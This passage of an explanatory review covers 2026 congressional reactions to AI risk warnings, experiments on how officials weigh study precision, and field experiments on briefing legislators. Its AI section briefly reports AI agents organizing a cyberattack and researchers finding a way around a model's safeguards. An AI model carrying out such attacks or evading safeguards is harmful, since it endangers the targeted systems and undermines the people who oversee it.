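Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Their proposals varied widely. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and he also arranged a private briefing for colleagues. Gallego proposed a special committee. Lieu promoted the kill switch bill again, but Moran, its cosponsor, called for prudent policymaking and said that AI needed to flourish.

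The resignation was sudden and public, but it did no harm and contained no new test result or measurement. Coxon reported what people in the company believed. A legislator could reasonably treat that as evidence, since employees may know things that outsiders do not, and Coxon had made a sacrifice by speaking. But this testimony about a risk gave legislators much less to check than the records of a break-in.

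The leaders who decide what Congress votes on responded differently. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, warned against burdensome rules and planned no vote on a general AI bill in the few working days left before the November election. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027 if they won a majority.

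The most senior Democrat on one committee was also unconvinced, telling Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that making such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility." Despite rejecting the warning, this lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly so that their own staff would not have to spend time learning about the subject.

There was also no agreement on a bill. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI supported talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let companies police themselves. In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in committee. California had enacted two AI safety laws by early September, one on outside assessments of new models and one on registering AI auditors, but its legislature had passed both before Coxon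 resigned.

Kingdon's account can explain why Congress did not pass a law even though there was a problem and there were proposals, because the politics were unfavorable. It could also have explained why Congress passed one, because the politics would then have looked favorable. To test the account, researchers would have to judge the political conditions before they knew the outcome. They have a chance to do this after the midterm elections, because Democrats will control the House from January 2027 and Lieu will join their leadership. If the kill switch bill then advances without another incident or warning, that would suggest party control had been the main obstacle.

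### Findings, incidents or insiders

Both AI incidents and an insider's resignation may have influenced officials in 2026. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their AI bill because, they wrote, recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to anonymous sources, Coxon's resignation was the main motivation for another bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating.

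A finding seems to have prompted faster action than either. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic said this happened after the government learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around one model's safeguards. The department lifted the restrictions later that month. Civil servants and appointees could act on a technical report under powers they already had, whereas Lieu needs a majority in both chambers. The difference in speed may therefore depend more on who received the evidence than on what kind it was.

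The reasons officials give are not reliable enough to show whether events or findings moved them. A senator who has wanted a law for years will naturally cite whatever is in the news. Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar may have had other reasons to negotiate in September, such as the coming election or OpenAI's campaign for a federal safety law, which reached many congressional offices the day after Coxon's post. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* describes candidates who saw AI as a political opportunity, though one of them, Alex Bores, lost a New York primary in June after campaigning on AI regulation.

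The order of events does not help much either. Congress normally takes most of August off, so some of the reaction to a July breach would have come in September anyway. By then the breach may have made members more willing to believe Coxon, and Coxon's warning may have made the breach seem more alarming. All the members heard about both, so no group heard about only one.

The three types of evidence also overlap. The senators learned how the agents had organized the attack because METR had investigated it, so much of their understanding of the incident came from a technical finding. Without the incident, METR might not have had a hearing at which to present its work. These two cases also attract notice because members of Congress reacted to them. Incidents and resignations that led to nothing are easier to overlook, and Senator Andy Kim pointed out at the hearing that companies may never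 report many incidents.

Researchers could learn more by studying members who had never spoken publicly about AI before July 2026. Dated speeches and press releases would show whether these members first raised the subject after the breach or after the resignation, and which one they mentioned. An experiment could separate the effects of different types of evidence. Researchers would randomly assign each legislative staffer to see a test result, an incident report or an employee's warning, all about the same danger, and record whether the staffer changed their estimate of the risk, asked for a briefing or recommended a bill.

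## Do officials give strong evidence more weight than weak evidence?

Once officials notice a finding, they have to judge how far to trust it. Two studies can report the same effect even though one followed thousands of people and the other a few dozen. An official who treats them alike will sometimes give too little weight to good evidence and sometimes act on a fluke. In the US cities that had tested their own letters, stronger results barely raised the adoption rate, but city staff may have judged the evidence well and not acted on it because of inertia. Researchers have therefore measured officials' judgment more directly, by recording what they believed before and after reading a study.

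### How far a belief should move

The Bayesian benchmark gives a formula for how far a person's best guess should move toward a new finding:

new belief = old belief + k × (finding − old belief)

k = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + variance of the finding)

Variance measures how widely the plausible values spread around a best guess. A large prior variance means the person is unsure, and a large variance of the finding means the study is imprecise. The number k is how far the person should move from the old belief toward the finding, as a fraction of the distance between them.

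Suppose an official expects a program to raise school enrollment by 2 percentage points and sees about a two-thirds chance that the true effect is between 0 and 4 points (a prior variance of 4). A study then finds an effect of 6 points.

| | Precise study | Imprecise study |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the finding | 1 | 16 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | About 4 to 8 | About −2 to 14 |
| k | 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 | 4 ÷ (4 + 16) = 0.2 |
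| New belief | 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 | 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.8 |

Someone who ignores precision changes their judgment by about the same amount after either study, perhaps to 4. That is too little after the precise study and too much after the imprecise one. If the studies were otherwise alike, the precise one would need 16 times as many participants, because the variance of a finding is inversely proportional to the sample size.

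The official should also become more certain. The new variance is the prior variance times the variance of the finding, divided by their sum. In the example, the variance falls from 4 to 0.8 after the precise study but only to 3.2 after the imprecise one.

The formula doesn't determine the prior, so two officials with very different priors can both follow it and still disagree. It also assumes that the margin of error covers every reason to doubt the study. An official who suspects that the researchers made mistakes, or that the program would work differently in their own jurisdiction, should use a larger variance for the finding and change their estimate less.

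### Beliefs at development-bank workshops

Vivalt and Coville compared real people with this benchmark between 2017 and 2019. They surveyed only 162 of the 526 eligible attendees at eight workshops, mainly because the interviewers could work only during breaks. They also interviewed past attendees by video and staff at the two banks' Washington headquarters, which brought the total to about 400 people. Only about 85 of these were government officials, and the rest were researchers and aid agency staff.

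Respondents considered hypothetical school meal and cash transfer programs in a place where 90 percent of children were already enrolled in school. They used sliders to show how likely they thought different effects on enrollment were, before and after seeing two invented results. A respondent who expected a gain of 2 points saw results of 1 and 4 points if assigned good news, or 0 and 3 points if assigned bad news. The researchers also randomly varied whether the results had confidence intervals of plus or minus 2 points, plus or minus 3 points, or none. They described the results as replications so that respondents would have no reason to discount them for coming from a different setting.

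The government officials' high expectations were not clearly wrong. Vivalt and Coville had 36 real estimates of how cash transfers affect enrollment. These averaged 4.4 points, and their spread was similar to that of the officials' best guesses. As a group, the officials may have expected about the right range of effects, although each was too sure of their own guess.

After seeing the new results, respondents showed signs of two biases. One was variance neglect, which means responding less to a study's precision than the benchmark requires. Someone with this bias may still trust a precise study more than an imprecise one, but not by enough. The evidence for it among the workshop and headquarters respondents is mixed, since only one of three analyses of their answers gave a statistically significant result. The bias appeared more consistently in a larger group of paid online survey takers.

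The other bias was asymmetric optimism, or updating more on good news than on bad. Good news roughly doubled the odds that a respondent would move more than halfway toward the new results. The median respondent reacted as though the findings were 0.23 percentage points better than they were.

To estimate the practical effect, Vivalt and Coville simulated a person with both biases who reads six studies of a program, a typical number in development economics. This person would end up expecting a gain of 4.5 points, while someone who followed the benchmark would expect 4.1. The biased person would also be too certain, feeling 95 percent sure that the true effect lay within a range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. The errors persisted even after nearly 50 studies. Vivalt and Coville warn against relying too heavily on these figures, which depend on the model and its starting values.

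The officials' biases did not differ significantly from those of the other groups, but the study included so few officials that it could have missed moderate differences. Still, the result gives no reason to think that officials interpret evidence much worse than the people who produce it.

The measurements were also noisy. The benchmark always gives a k between 0 and 1, but only 55 percent of the calculated values fell in that range. Part of the reason may be that the two results differed from the respondent's own guess by only half a point on average. At that distance, a quarter-point slip with the sliders would change k by 0.5.

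Respondents paid more attention to precision when they had money to allocate. In another part of the survey, 308 people divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen respondent's decision. They saw real results for both programs, but which cash-transfer results they saw was random. When those results had wide confidence intervals, respondents allocated 8.4 percentage points less of the money to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research. This is a sensible reaction to uncertainty, and it shows that variance neglect does not mean ignoring precision altogether.

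### Confidence intervals and sample sizes

Some people may underreact to precision because they do not understand confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville tested this with 877 online workers, who could spend tokens to see a study's result before guessing a program's effect. They won a bonus for a good guess and kept the value of unspent tokens. The researchers expressed the same levels of precision in three ways and calculated how much someone following the benchmark would have paid.

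| How the worker learned the study's precision | Tokens offered for the most precise study | Tokens offered for the least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Equivalent 99 percent interval | 24.0 | 18.5 |
| Equivalent sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |
| Bayesian benchmark | 39.8 | 4.9 |

The workers offered more for a 99 percent interval than for the equivalent 95 percent interval, although both describe the same study. They seem to have thought that a higher percentage meant better evidence. Showing them sample sizes widened the gap between the highest and lowest offers from 5 tokens to 11, but the benchmark gap was 35, so they still responded far too little to the strength of the evidence.

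This is the basis for advising researchers to give policymakers sample sizes, but the experiment did not specifically recruit officials. The workers had also passed strict attention checks that about 90 percent of people failed, so busy officials who skim a brief may gain less from the change. Sample size can also mislead, because precision depends on how much the outcome varies from person to person as well.

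In a separate question about temperatures, respondents from the workshops and headquarters moved further toward new information when it came with more statistical detail. Vivalt's blog post *Variance neglect* recommends bringing a lot of data when the news is bad. More data may make an audience more willing to change its mind, but it does not necessarily help people distinguish strong evidence from weak.

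### Brazilian officials and real trials

The beliefs experiment by Hjort and colleagues used real findings and a much larger sample: 764 municipal officials, nearly half of them mayors, recruited at 14 conferences in Brazil. Working alone, the officials estimated how much an early-childhood program would improve children's cognitive skills if their own municipality adopted it. They could then buy the result of a randomized trial, knowing only the trial's location and sample size. The trials came from Jamaica (130 participants), Michigan (123), Colombia (1,420) and the United States as a whole (4,667).

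The officials each had 100 tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States, and on average they offered 45 of them to learn one result. The researchers valued 45 tickets at about US$36 by checking how many tickets some officials would trade for gift cards. This was less than 1 percent of a mayor's monthly wage, but 99 percent of the officials offered something. The tickets were their own, so their offers do not show whether they would spend public money on research. The researchers then gave most of the officials the result for free, so the people who learned it were not only those who wanted it most.

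Officials offered 9 percent more for the large trials than for the small ones and gave them more weight. In an analysis that adjusted for the trials' locations, they moved 46 percent of the way toward a large trial's finding and 33 percent of the way toward a small trial's. They also gave about 30 percent less weight to the second trial they read than to the first, which fits the benchmark because the first trial should have made them more certain.

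Hjort and colleagues had only officials' best guesses, so they could not calculate each official's correct k, but they could check whether officials responded enough to sample size. In the formula, k ÷ (1 − k) equals the prior variance divided by the variance of the finding. If precision depends only on sample size, this ratio should have been about 11 times as high for the Colombian trial as for the Jamaican one, but it was only 1.8 times as high. For the national US trial and the Michigan trial, it should have differed by a factor of 38 but differed by only 5.4.

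This looks like variance neglect, but some of the shortfall may be reasonable. Testing more children in Colombia doesn't make it more certain that a program would work equally well in Brazil. If officials were mainly unsure about that, they had good reason to give sample size less weight than the calculation does.

The officials did not offer significantly more for the Colombian and Jamaican trials than for the American ones, or give them more weight, although Colombia and Jamaica might seem more like Brazil. In a follow-up survey, officials disagreed about which countries' conditions resembled Brazil's, and some thought the United States was the better match. The researchers had no comparable Brazilian trial to offer, so they could have missed a preference for Brazilian evidence.

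The large trials also found smaller effects, and officials may have trusted those trials more only because modest effects seemed more believable. At six of the conferences, however, the researchers had reported smaller, longer-term effects for the small trials, and the preference for large samples did not change significantly. Among officials who preferred large trials, 59 percent cited statistical precision as their reason, and another 23 percent thought larger trials were more likely to have tested a program at full scale.

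Twenty-eight percent of the officials did not change their estimate. The researchers had checked that the officials noticed the finding, and nearly all of them had been willing to pay for it, so indifference is not a good explanation. Some may have been very sure of their first answer. Others may have changed their minds by too little to show, because the tablet accepted estimates only in steps of 0.1 standard deviations. An official who moved from 0.46 to 0.54 would have entered 0.5 both times. Another 15 percent moved away from the finding and 13 percent moved past it, and rounding could account for some of these answers too.

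### Do officials discount bad news?

Vivalt and Coville found that people updated more on good news, while Hjort and colleagues found no such bias, but both results are compatible with a small bias. In Hjort and colleagues' study, officials in Brazil gave findings that exceeded their expectations 0.02 more weight than findings that fell short (standard error 0.07). Vivalt and Coville's largest workshop estimate was 0.17 (standard error 0.06). If the two measures are comparable, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time even if both groups had the same true bias.

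The study may also have missed a tendency among the Brazilian officials to discount bad news. The findings were real, so officials with low expectations tended to get good news and those with high expectations tended to get bad news. The bad news also came mostly from the large trials, which officials trusted more, and this extra trust could have offset the discounting. Hjort and colleagues therefore analyzed the large and small trials separately. They still found no significant bias, but the estimate for the large trials had a standard error of 0.21, which is too imprecise to rule one out.

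Vivalt and Coville avoided these problems by assigning good and bad news at random, but very few of their respondents thought a program could reduce enrollment. Someone who expects a gain of 2 points and rules out any harm can revise upward further than downward, and might respond more to good news without being biased. Vivalt and Coville tested for lopsided priors and found none in most cases, but most respondents had spread their probability over five or fewer values, which makes lopsidedness hard to detect. When they dropped everyone whose k was below 0 or above 1, the estimated bias fell from 0.17 to 0.08 and was no longer significant.

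In another experiment, officials responded reasonably to a disappointing result. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes a trial in which financial incentives did not significantly increase participation in college savings accounts. Researchers told a randomly chosen group of officials who run such programs about this result. Officials who heard it put less emphasis on expanding the trial and were more interested in funding new evaluations than those who had not.

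### Which studies officials prefer

Officials often choose between studies that differ in internal and external validity as well as sample size. A study has internal validity if its design supports its conclusion about the people it covered, as when researchers assign the program at random. It has external validity to the extent that the result also holds elsewhere.

*Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (Nakajima, 2021) asked officials in US state and local education agencies to choose between studies. The officials preferred larger studies and studies from places similar to their own. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) cites this work as evidence that policymakers care relatively more about external validity and less about internal validity.

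Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, found a strong preference for local knowledge in a similar experiment with the two development banks. Policymakers would accept a program whose estimated effect on enrollment was 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it, and 6.4 points smaller if the evaluation evidence came from their own country. Both figures exceed the 4.4-point average effect in the 36 cash transfer estimates, so a local recommendation could outweigh the measured benefit of a typical program.

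Whether this is a mistake depends on how much programs' effects vary from place to place. If they vary widely, a rough local study may predict better than a careful foreign one. A local expert may also know that a district has no kitchens for a school meals program, which no foreign trial would reveal. But conducting a study nearby does not remove serious bias. Vivalt thinks calling any of these choices right or wrong would require very strong assumptions.

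Weak evidence can also be good enough for one decision and not for another. An official can reasonably decide to pilot a program because of a focus group, but not to adopt it nationwide. *What policymakers want* (2026) describes an experiment that allows for this by asking participants which programs they would recommend for pilot testing or for implementation. The evidence for each program came from a focus group, correlational data, a before-and-after comparison or a randomized experiment.

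### Making the size of an effect easier to judge

An official who trusts a study still has to work out what its numbers imply for a decision. Toma and Bell studied this step with 191 US federal employees, from 22 agencies, whose jobs involved evidence about programs. Their experiment was about the size of a program's effects rather than the strength of the evidence, but officials have to turn statistics into a decision in both cases.

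The employees read about six hypothetical programs and gave the highest cost at which they would fund each one. The descriptions stated how many people the program reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether it changed the outcome that mattered or only an earlier step, such as clicks on an advertisement. Toma and Bell combined these facts into one measure of impact and calculated the elasticity, which is the percentage change in an employee's valuation for each 1 percent change in impact. With an elasticity of 1, an employee would value a program ten times as highly if it had ten times the impact. The last column of the table shows, for each measured elasticity, how many times as highly an employee would value a program with ten times the impact.

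| How the employee saw the program | Elasticity | Value placed on ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.33 | 2.1 times as much |
| With the yearly cost per person helped | 0.53 | 3.4 times as much |
| Beside another version of the same program | 0.59 | 3.9 times as much |

An elasticity below 1 can be reasonable. An agency with a small budget cannot pay a thousand times more for a program with a thousand times the impact, and an official may place some value on launching a program regardless of its size. But the employees could have calculated the cost figures from the description, so the figures gave them no new information. If their original valuations had reflected only what they wanted, seeing the figures should not have changed their answers.

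Both aids worked mostly by lowering the value employees placed on the least effective programs. Seeing two versions together helped employees recognize the better one, but they still distinguished poorly among the weaker versions. When employees later judged a program without help, they were no more sensitive to impact than before. An agency would therefore have to build such comparisons into its regular funding forms instead of demonstrating them once.

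Toma and Bell also gave 500 members of the public both aids together, and their elasticity rose from 0.21 to about 0.60. The researchers did not test the combination on officials. The hypothetical setting may also have exaggerated the benefit, because respondents who are shown a cost per person can take it as a sign that they should care about it most. In a real decision, officials would also consider who benefits and which politicians support the program.

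### One study or a summary of several

Another way to strengthen evidence is to pool the results of several studies in a meta-analysis, which usually gives a more precise estimate than any one of them. Under the benchmark, a meta-analysis should therefore change beliefs more than a single study.

*Learning about Cumulative Learning*, by Nellis, Dunning and colleagues, tested this at a one-day event in Washington with 55 participants. Only 21 percent worked for the government, and just over half worked for nonprofits. The event presented six coordinated field experiments from five countries on whether telling voters about politicians' performance changes how they vote. All six had found little or no effect.

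Every participant attended four presentations in random order: one on one of the six experiments, one on a meta-analysis of five of them, one on an older study from Brazil that found a large effect, and one with no useful information. After each presentation, they predicted the result of the experiment left out of their meta-analysis and divided an imaginary $1 million among three programs to improve political accountability.

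When Nellis and colleagues compared the meta-analysis directly with the single experiment, the difference was significant for only one of the six outcomes, the share of money for informing voters. Compared with the uninformative talk, the meta-analysis had a significant effect on four outcomes and the single experiment on none. With fewer than 50 people in each comparison, their study could have missed a real advantage for the meta-analysis.

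The participants became much better at predicting research results but only slightly more doubtful of the program. Before the presentations, 27 percent correctly predicted that the missing experiment would find no significant effect of bad news about a politician on vote choice. By the end, 71 percent did. Yet 61 percent still thought that such news would make voters somewhat less likely to support the politician, and the share of money for the program fell by only 6 percentage points. These answers are consistent, because a study can fail to detect a small, real effect. Participants may also have thought that a different version of the program would work, or that the program would succeed in other countries.

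Nellis and colleagues also checked whether the order of the presentations mattered. Under the benchmark, people who start with the same prior and see the same evidence should end with the same belief, whatever the order. Beliefs differed between groups after the first presentation but not significantly after the last. This is consistent with the benchmark, although the test used only about 45 people. The task was also fairly easy because the six experiments agreed. A meta-analysis of conflicting results would require officials to decide which studies resembled their own case.

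### Training officials in statistics

Decision aids and summaries do part of the work of weighing evidence for officials, while training tries to teach them to weigh it themselves. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) describes a course for senior civil servants in Pakistan, whom the researchers call deputy ministers. The course taught econometrics, the use of statistics to study economic and social questions, and concentrated on how to tell whether a policy caused an outcome.

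The researchers let the trainees choose between a high and a low chance of receiving a popular econometrics book instead of a self-help book, and then drew lots. This separated the effect of the training from the trainees' interest in it. According to the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, the academy was teaching remotely because of COVID, which made it easier to give classmates different material. The trainees watched lectures by their book's authors, summarized the chapters and discussed how to apply the ideas at work.

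The econometrics group scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher on national exams in research methods and public policy, according to a 2022 conference abstract by Mehmood. In later slides, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) report that the training quadrupled the amount trainees said they would pay for evidence from randomized trials and halved what they would pay for correlational evidence. Trainees rated quantitative evidence as 50 percent more important, and qualitative evidence as no less important. They were also twice as likely to recommend funding for policies that had evidence from randomized trials, and recommended three times as much money for them. The training had no effect on recommendations for policies without such evidence.

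These effects are much larger than those of the decision aids, and they directly concern the strength of evidence. The lack of effect on policies without trial evidence suggests that the trainees had not simply become more generous with public money. But the course taught them to value randomized trials, and some may have given the answers they thought their instructors wanted. This is less likely to explain the exam scores, which measured knowledge.

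The trainees may also have learned to look for the label "randomized trial" without learning to judge precision. A trial with 50 participants can be less informative than a large, careful study that used another method. Researchers could test whether the training improved officials' judgment by showing trained and untrained officials both kinds of study, varying the sample sizes, and comparing each group's change in beliefs with the benchmark.

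## Does information change how legislators vote and act?

An official may assess a study accurately and still vote the way their party wants. Legislators vote and sign bills in public, so researchers can observe whether information changes what they do. To test this, researchers have sent information to randomly chosen legislators and compared their actions with those of the rest.

Few of these field experiments tested the effect of technical evidence. Some gave legislators polls of their constituents, and others pressured them, for instance by having voters call. A legislator who changes a vote after calls from voters would not necessarily have changed it after reading a research report.

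### Research briefings in a Southern legislature

The most direct test of research's effect on legislators comes from the political scientist Adam Zelizer, who spent two years working in the legislature of an unnamed Southern state, where members served part-time and had few staff. In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), he describes working as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' affairs, and briefing legislators about pending bills.

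These legislators seem to have lacked information about veterans. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans' groups, and the legislature had abolished its committee on veterans. In the last two-year assembly with the committee, the median House member cosponsored, or publicly signed on to, 12.5 percent of veterans bills. In the next assembly, the median fell to 4.7 percent, with no similar fall for other bills.

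The experiment covered 16 veterans bills and 76 of the 99 House members. For each member, Zelizer picked four bills at random and explained them in a private meeting, leaving the other 12 for comparison. Because every member had both explained and unexplained bills, a few members who sign almost everything could not distort the result.

Members also received a one-page report on each bill, covering current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. One bill concerned students training as military officers, who could lose a state scholarship because their extra courses counted toward a limit on credit hours. The report on that bill explained the rule and estimated that an exemption would cost at least $200,000 a year. Zelizer told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups wanted.

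Every member agreed to a meeting, and Zelizer briefed 74 of the 76 in person. The effect of being offered a briefing is therefore nearly the same as the effect of receiving one, unlike in the Brazilian tax-letter experiment, where most invited mayors did not attend.

Members cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills that Zelizer had explained to them and 8.1 percent of the others. The estimated effect, adjusted for differences between bills and between members, is 5.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 8.4). This is an increase of about 60 percent from a low starting rate, and amounts to about 16 extra signatures from 76 meetings, or one for every five meetings.

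The briefings may have worked only by reminding members that the bills existed. Zelizer argues against this because the effect was about the same for bills that reached the House floor, which members would have heard of anyway, and bills that did not. But a briefing could have led a member to sign a bill before it reached the floor. A better comparison would be a meeting that discussed a bill but presented no research, which the experiment did not include.

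Votes on one bill give some evidence that the content of the briefings mattered. Zelizer's briefings criticized the bill because it contained a drafting error. The published percentages imply that 16 of the 21 members who heard the criticism voted for the bill, compared with 51 of the 55 who did not hear it, a difference of about 17 percentage points with a standard error of 9. No other bill in the experiment drew an opposing vote, so this is the experiment's only evidence that research affected votes. The result depends on a few members, and Zelizer acknowledges singling out the bill after the fact.

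The sponsor had also corrected the error before the House voted, so some briefed members may have voted against the bill because of the original error. If so, the briefing changed votes without making those votes better informed.

### Who responded to the briefings

Zelizer estimated how inclined each member was to support a bill from how often they had cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills, rather than by asking members in advance what they thought of it. Briefings raised the cosponsorship rate from 5.1 to 10.7 percent among members with an average inclination, but made little difference among those who rarely supported the sponsor.

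Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, found that information persuaded members who already leaned toward a bill but not those who leaned against it, and describes this pattern as polarization. But the members who leaned against the bill may not have rejected the research. If a briefing makes everyone slightly more favorable, only the members who were already close to signing the bill will sign it.

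The pattern is also uncertain. It is statistically significant when Zelizer measures inclination with signatures from the same session, which the briefings might have influenced, but not with signatures from the previous session, which the briefings could not have affected.

### The same research from an advocate

The following year, the researchers repeated the experiment in the same legislature with 81 members and 16 veterans bills, and added a second messenger (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023, *The Limits of Lobbying*). They randomly assigned some members to the caucus staffer and others to a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature. Both delivered the same policy information face to face. The advocate reported meeting 22 of the 24 members assigned to him.

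The advocate's visits had no detectable effect on cosponsorship (an estimated −1.2 percentage points, standard error 2.1). The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by an estimated 4.0 points, close to the first year's result. Camp and colleagues conclude that the information influenced legislators when it came from a nonpartisan staffer but not when it came from a lobbyist.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The staffer's effect was not statistically significant by itself (standard error 3.1 points). Members had cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills the staffer explained and 16.3 percent of those in the control group, but most of this difference arose because two popular bills happened to come up often in the staffer's briefings. The gap between the two messengers is about 5 points, with a standard error of nearly 4, so it could be due to chance.

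Camp and colleagues also ran three trials in a Northern legislature with well-paid members and year-round sessions. In 2016 and 2017, a college's lobbyist asked more than 200 legislators to post on Twitter in support of two items in the state budget. Each legislator received a page of research about one of the items, chosen at random. The research did not make them more likely to post about that item. In 2018, the president of a colleges' association e-mailed economic forecasts and a similar request to about half of 196 legislators. Nobody in either group posted.

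The 2018 trial provides almost no evidence about persuasion, because a legislator might have found the forecasts convincing and still not wanted to post about them. In the two earlier trials, only about 3 percent of legislators posted without the research. Some offices replied to the lobbyist's e-mails, so at least some people read them, but Camp and colleagues could not tell how many.

### Polls of constituents

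Legislators may also lack information about what voters want. In 2008, New Mexico's legislature met in a special session to consider the governor's spending proposals. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

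Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter had much less success when they offered officials data on constituents' opinions in a study published in 2021. Few of the officials opened the material, and officials' perceptions of public opinion hardly changed. The New Mexico legislators may have paid more attention because their survey results concerned a decision they were about to make.

The New Mexico result shows that information can affect recorded votes, but the legislators learned what voters thought of the spending, not whether it would work. Legislators can also learn something about their chances of reelection from a poll, so they might follow it while ignoring a technical report on the same proposals.

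### E-mails, phone calls and fact-checkers

Daniel Bergan, who studies political campaigns, tested whether pressure from voters changes how legislators vote. He worked with the American Cancer Society on its campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire, according to Bridge Michigan's *Want tougher gun laws*. He randomly chose which legislators the campaign would target, and the campaign encouraged those legislators' constituents to e-mail them. Bergan estimates that the e-mails increased support for the bill on critical votes by about 20 percentage points.

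This is a large effect for a small campaign. *Writing your representatives*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that each targeted legislator received an average of only three e-mails. New Hampshire's legislators each represent about 3,000 people, so three e-mails may be more than they usually get about a bill.

Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, tested phone calls in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a bill that would require schools to have an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned constituents and read them a description of the bill, which included the story of a boy who had killed himself after older students assaulted him. The callers then offered to connect constituents to their legislator's office. The researchers randomly assigned legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks, or none.

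In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015), legislators assigned to receive calls from constituents were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for a bill on school bullying policies. The number of calls made no further difference, although 65 calls should have worked better than 22 if legislators were counting how many voters they might lose. The calls may instead have alerted them to a bill they had not thought about. If so, the calls worked partly as information, though they contained no research on whether school policies reduce bullying.

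Another form of pressure is a threat to a politician's reputation. In a study published in 2015, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent state legislators letters warning that fact-checkers could damage their standing with voters. Legislators who were sent the warning were less likely to have the accuracy of their statements challenged in public. They may have become more careful with facts or made fewer checkable claims.

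### Research compared with pressure

The table gives the main estimates in percentage points, with standard errors where the researchers reported them.

| What legislators received | Who received it | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research briefing from a caucus staffer, first year | 76 Southern legislators, 74 of them in person | Cosponsoring the bill | +5.0 (standard error 1.7) |
| Research briefing from the staffer, second year | 29 assigned, 25 met | Cosponsoring the bill | +4.0 (3.1) |
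| The same research from an advocate | 24 assigned, 22 met | Cosponsoring the bill | −1.2 (2.1) |
| Research from a college lobbyist, 2016 | 210 Northern legislators; unknown number read it | Posting support | −1.4 (1.4) |
| Research from the same lobbyist, 2017 | 206 Northern legislators; unknown number read it | Posting support | −0.9 (1.7) |
| Forecasts from a colleges' association, 2018 | About half of 196 Northern legislators | Posting support | 0, as nobody posted |
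| Poll of their own district | Half of New Mexico's legislators | Votes on state spending | Much closer to district opinion |
| Data on constituents' opinions | US elected officials, few of whom opened it | Perceptions of public opinion | Almost none |
| About three e-mails from constituents | New Hampshire legislators | Votes on smoke-free workplaces | About +20, statistically significant |
| About 22 to 65 calls from constituents | Michigan legislators | Final vote on school bullying | +11 to 12, statistically significant |
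| Letter about fact-checkers | US state legislators | Public challenges to their accuracy | Fewer challenges |

Contact from constituents had the largest estimated effects, but this doesn't mean that a phone call is more than twice as persuasive as a briefing. Members of the Southern legislature cosponsored only 8 percent of veterans bills without a briefing, so an increase of 5 points was large. Cosponsoring is also optional, whereas a legislator present for a vote has to do something. The only estimate of how research affected a vote is 17 points, for the bill with the drafting error. This is similar to the effects of e-mails and calls, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to more than 30 points.

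An experiment is more informative if it tests several approaches on the same bill. Camp and colleagues describe one by Alan Yan (2020), in which a call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's legislation, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In another, by Christian Grose and colleagues (2022), lobbyists won legislators' public support by taking their aides to dinner, but not by lobbying the aides in the capitol building. Neither result suggests that policy expertise alone reliably changes legislators' behavior.

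The evidence that constituents can change legislators' votes is therefore better than the evidence that research can. The experiments do not show how much larger constituents' effect is, or whether it would still be larger for a technical question on which voters have no opinion. The fact-checking letters don't help with this comparison, because Nyhan and Reifler measured the accuracy of public statements, not votes.

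### Obscure bills and undecided members

Most of these bills received little publicity. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change US senators' positions on a famous issue such as the Affordable Care Act. Bergan likewise expects calls to have smaller effects on bills that are well publicized and divide the parties. Legislators have usually heard the arguments about such bills already, and their party leaders are watching how they vote.

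These predictions are reasonable, but none of the experiments tested them by sending the same material about both an obscure and a prominent bill. The Michigan bill was also somewhat controversial, since some Republicans saw it as a way to promote gay rights. Bergan and Cole checked whether the calls affected ten kinds of legislator differently, including Republicans, first-term members and those from closely contested districts. Only the difference between the parties was statistically significant, and not after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

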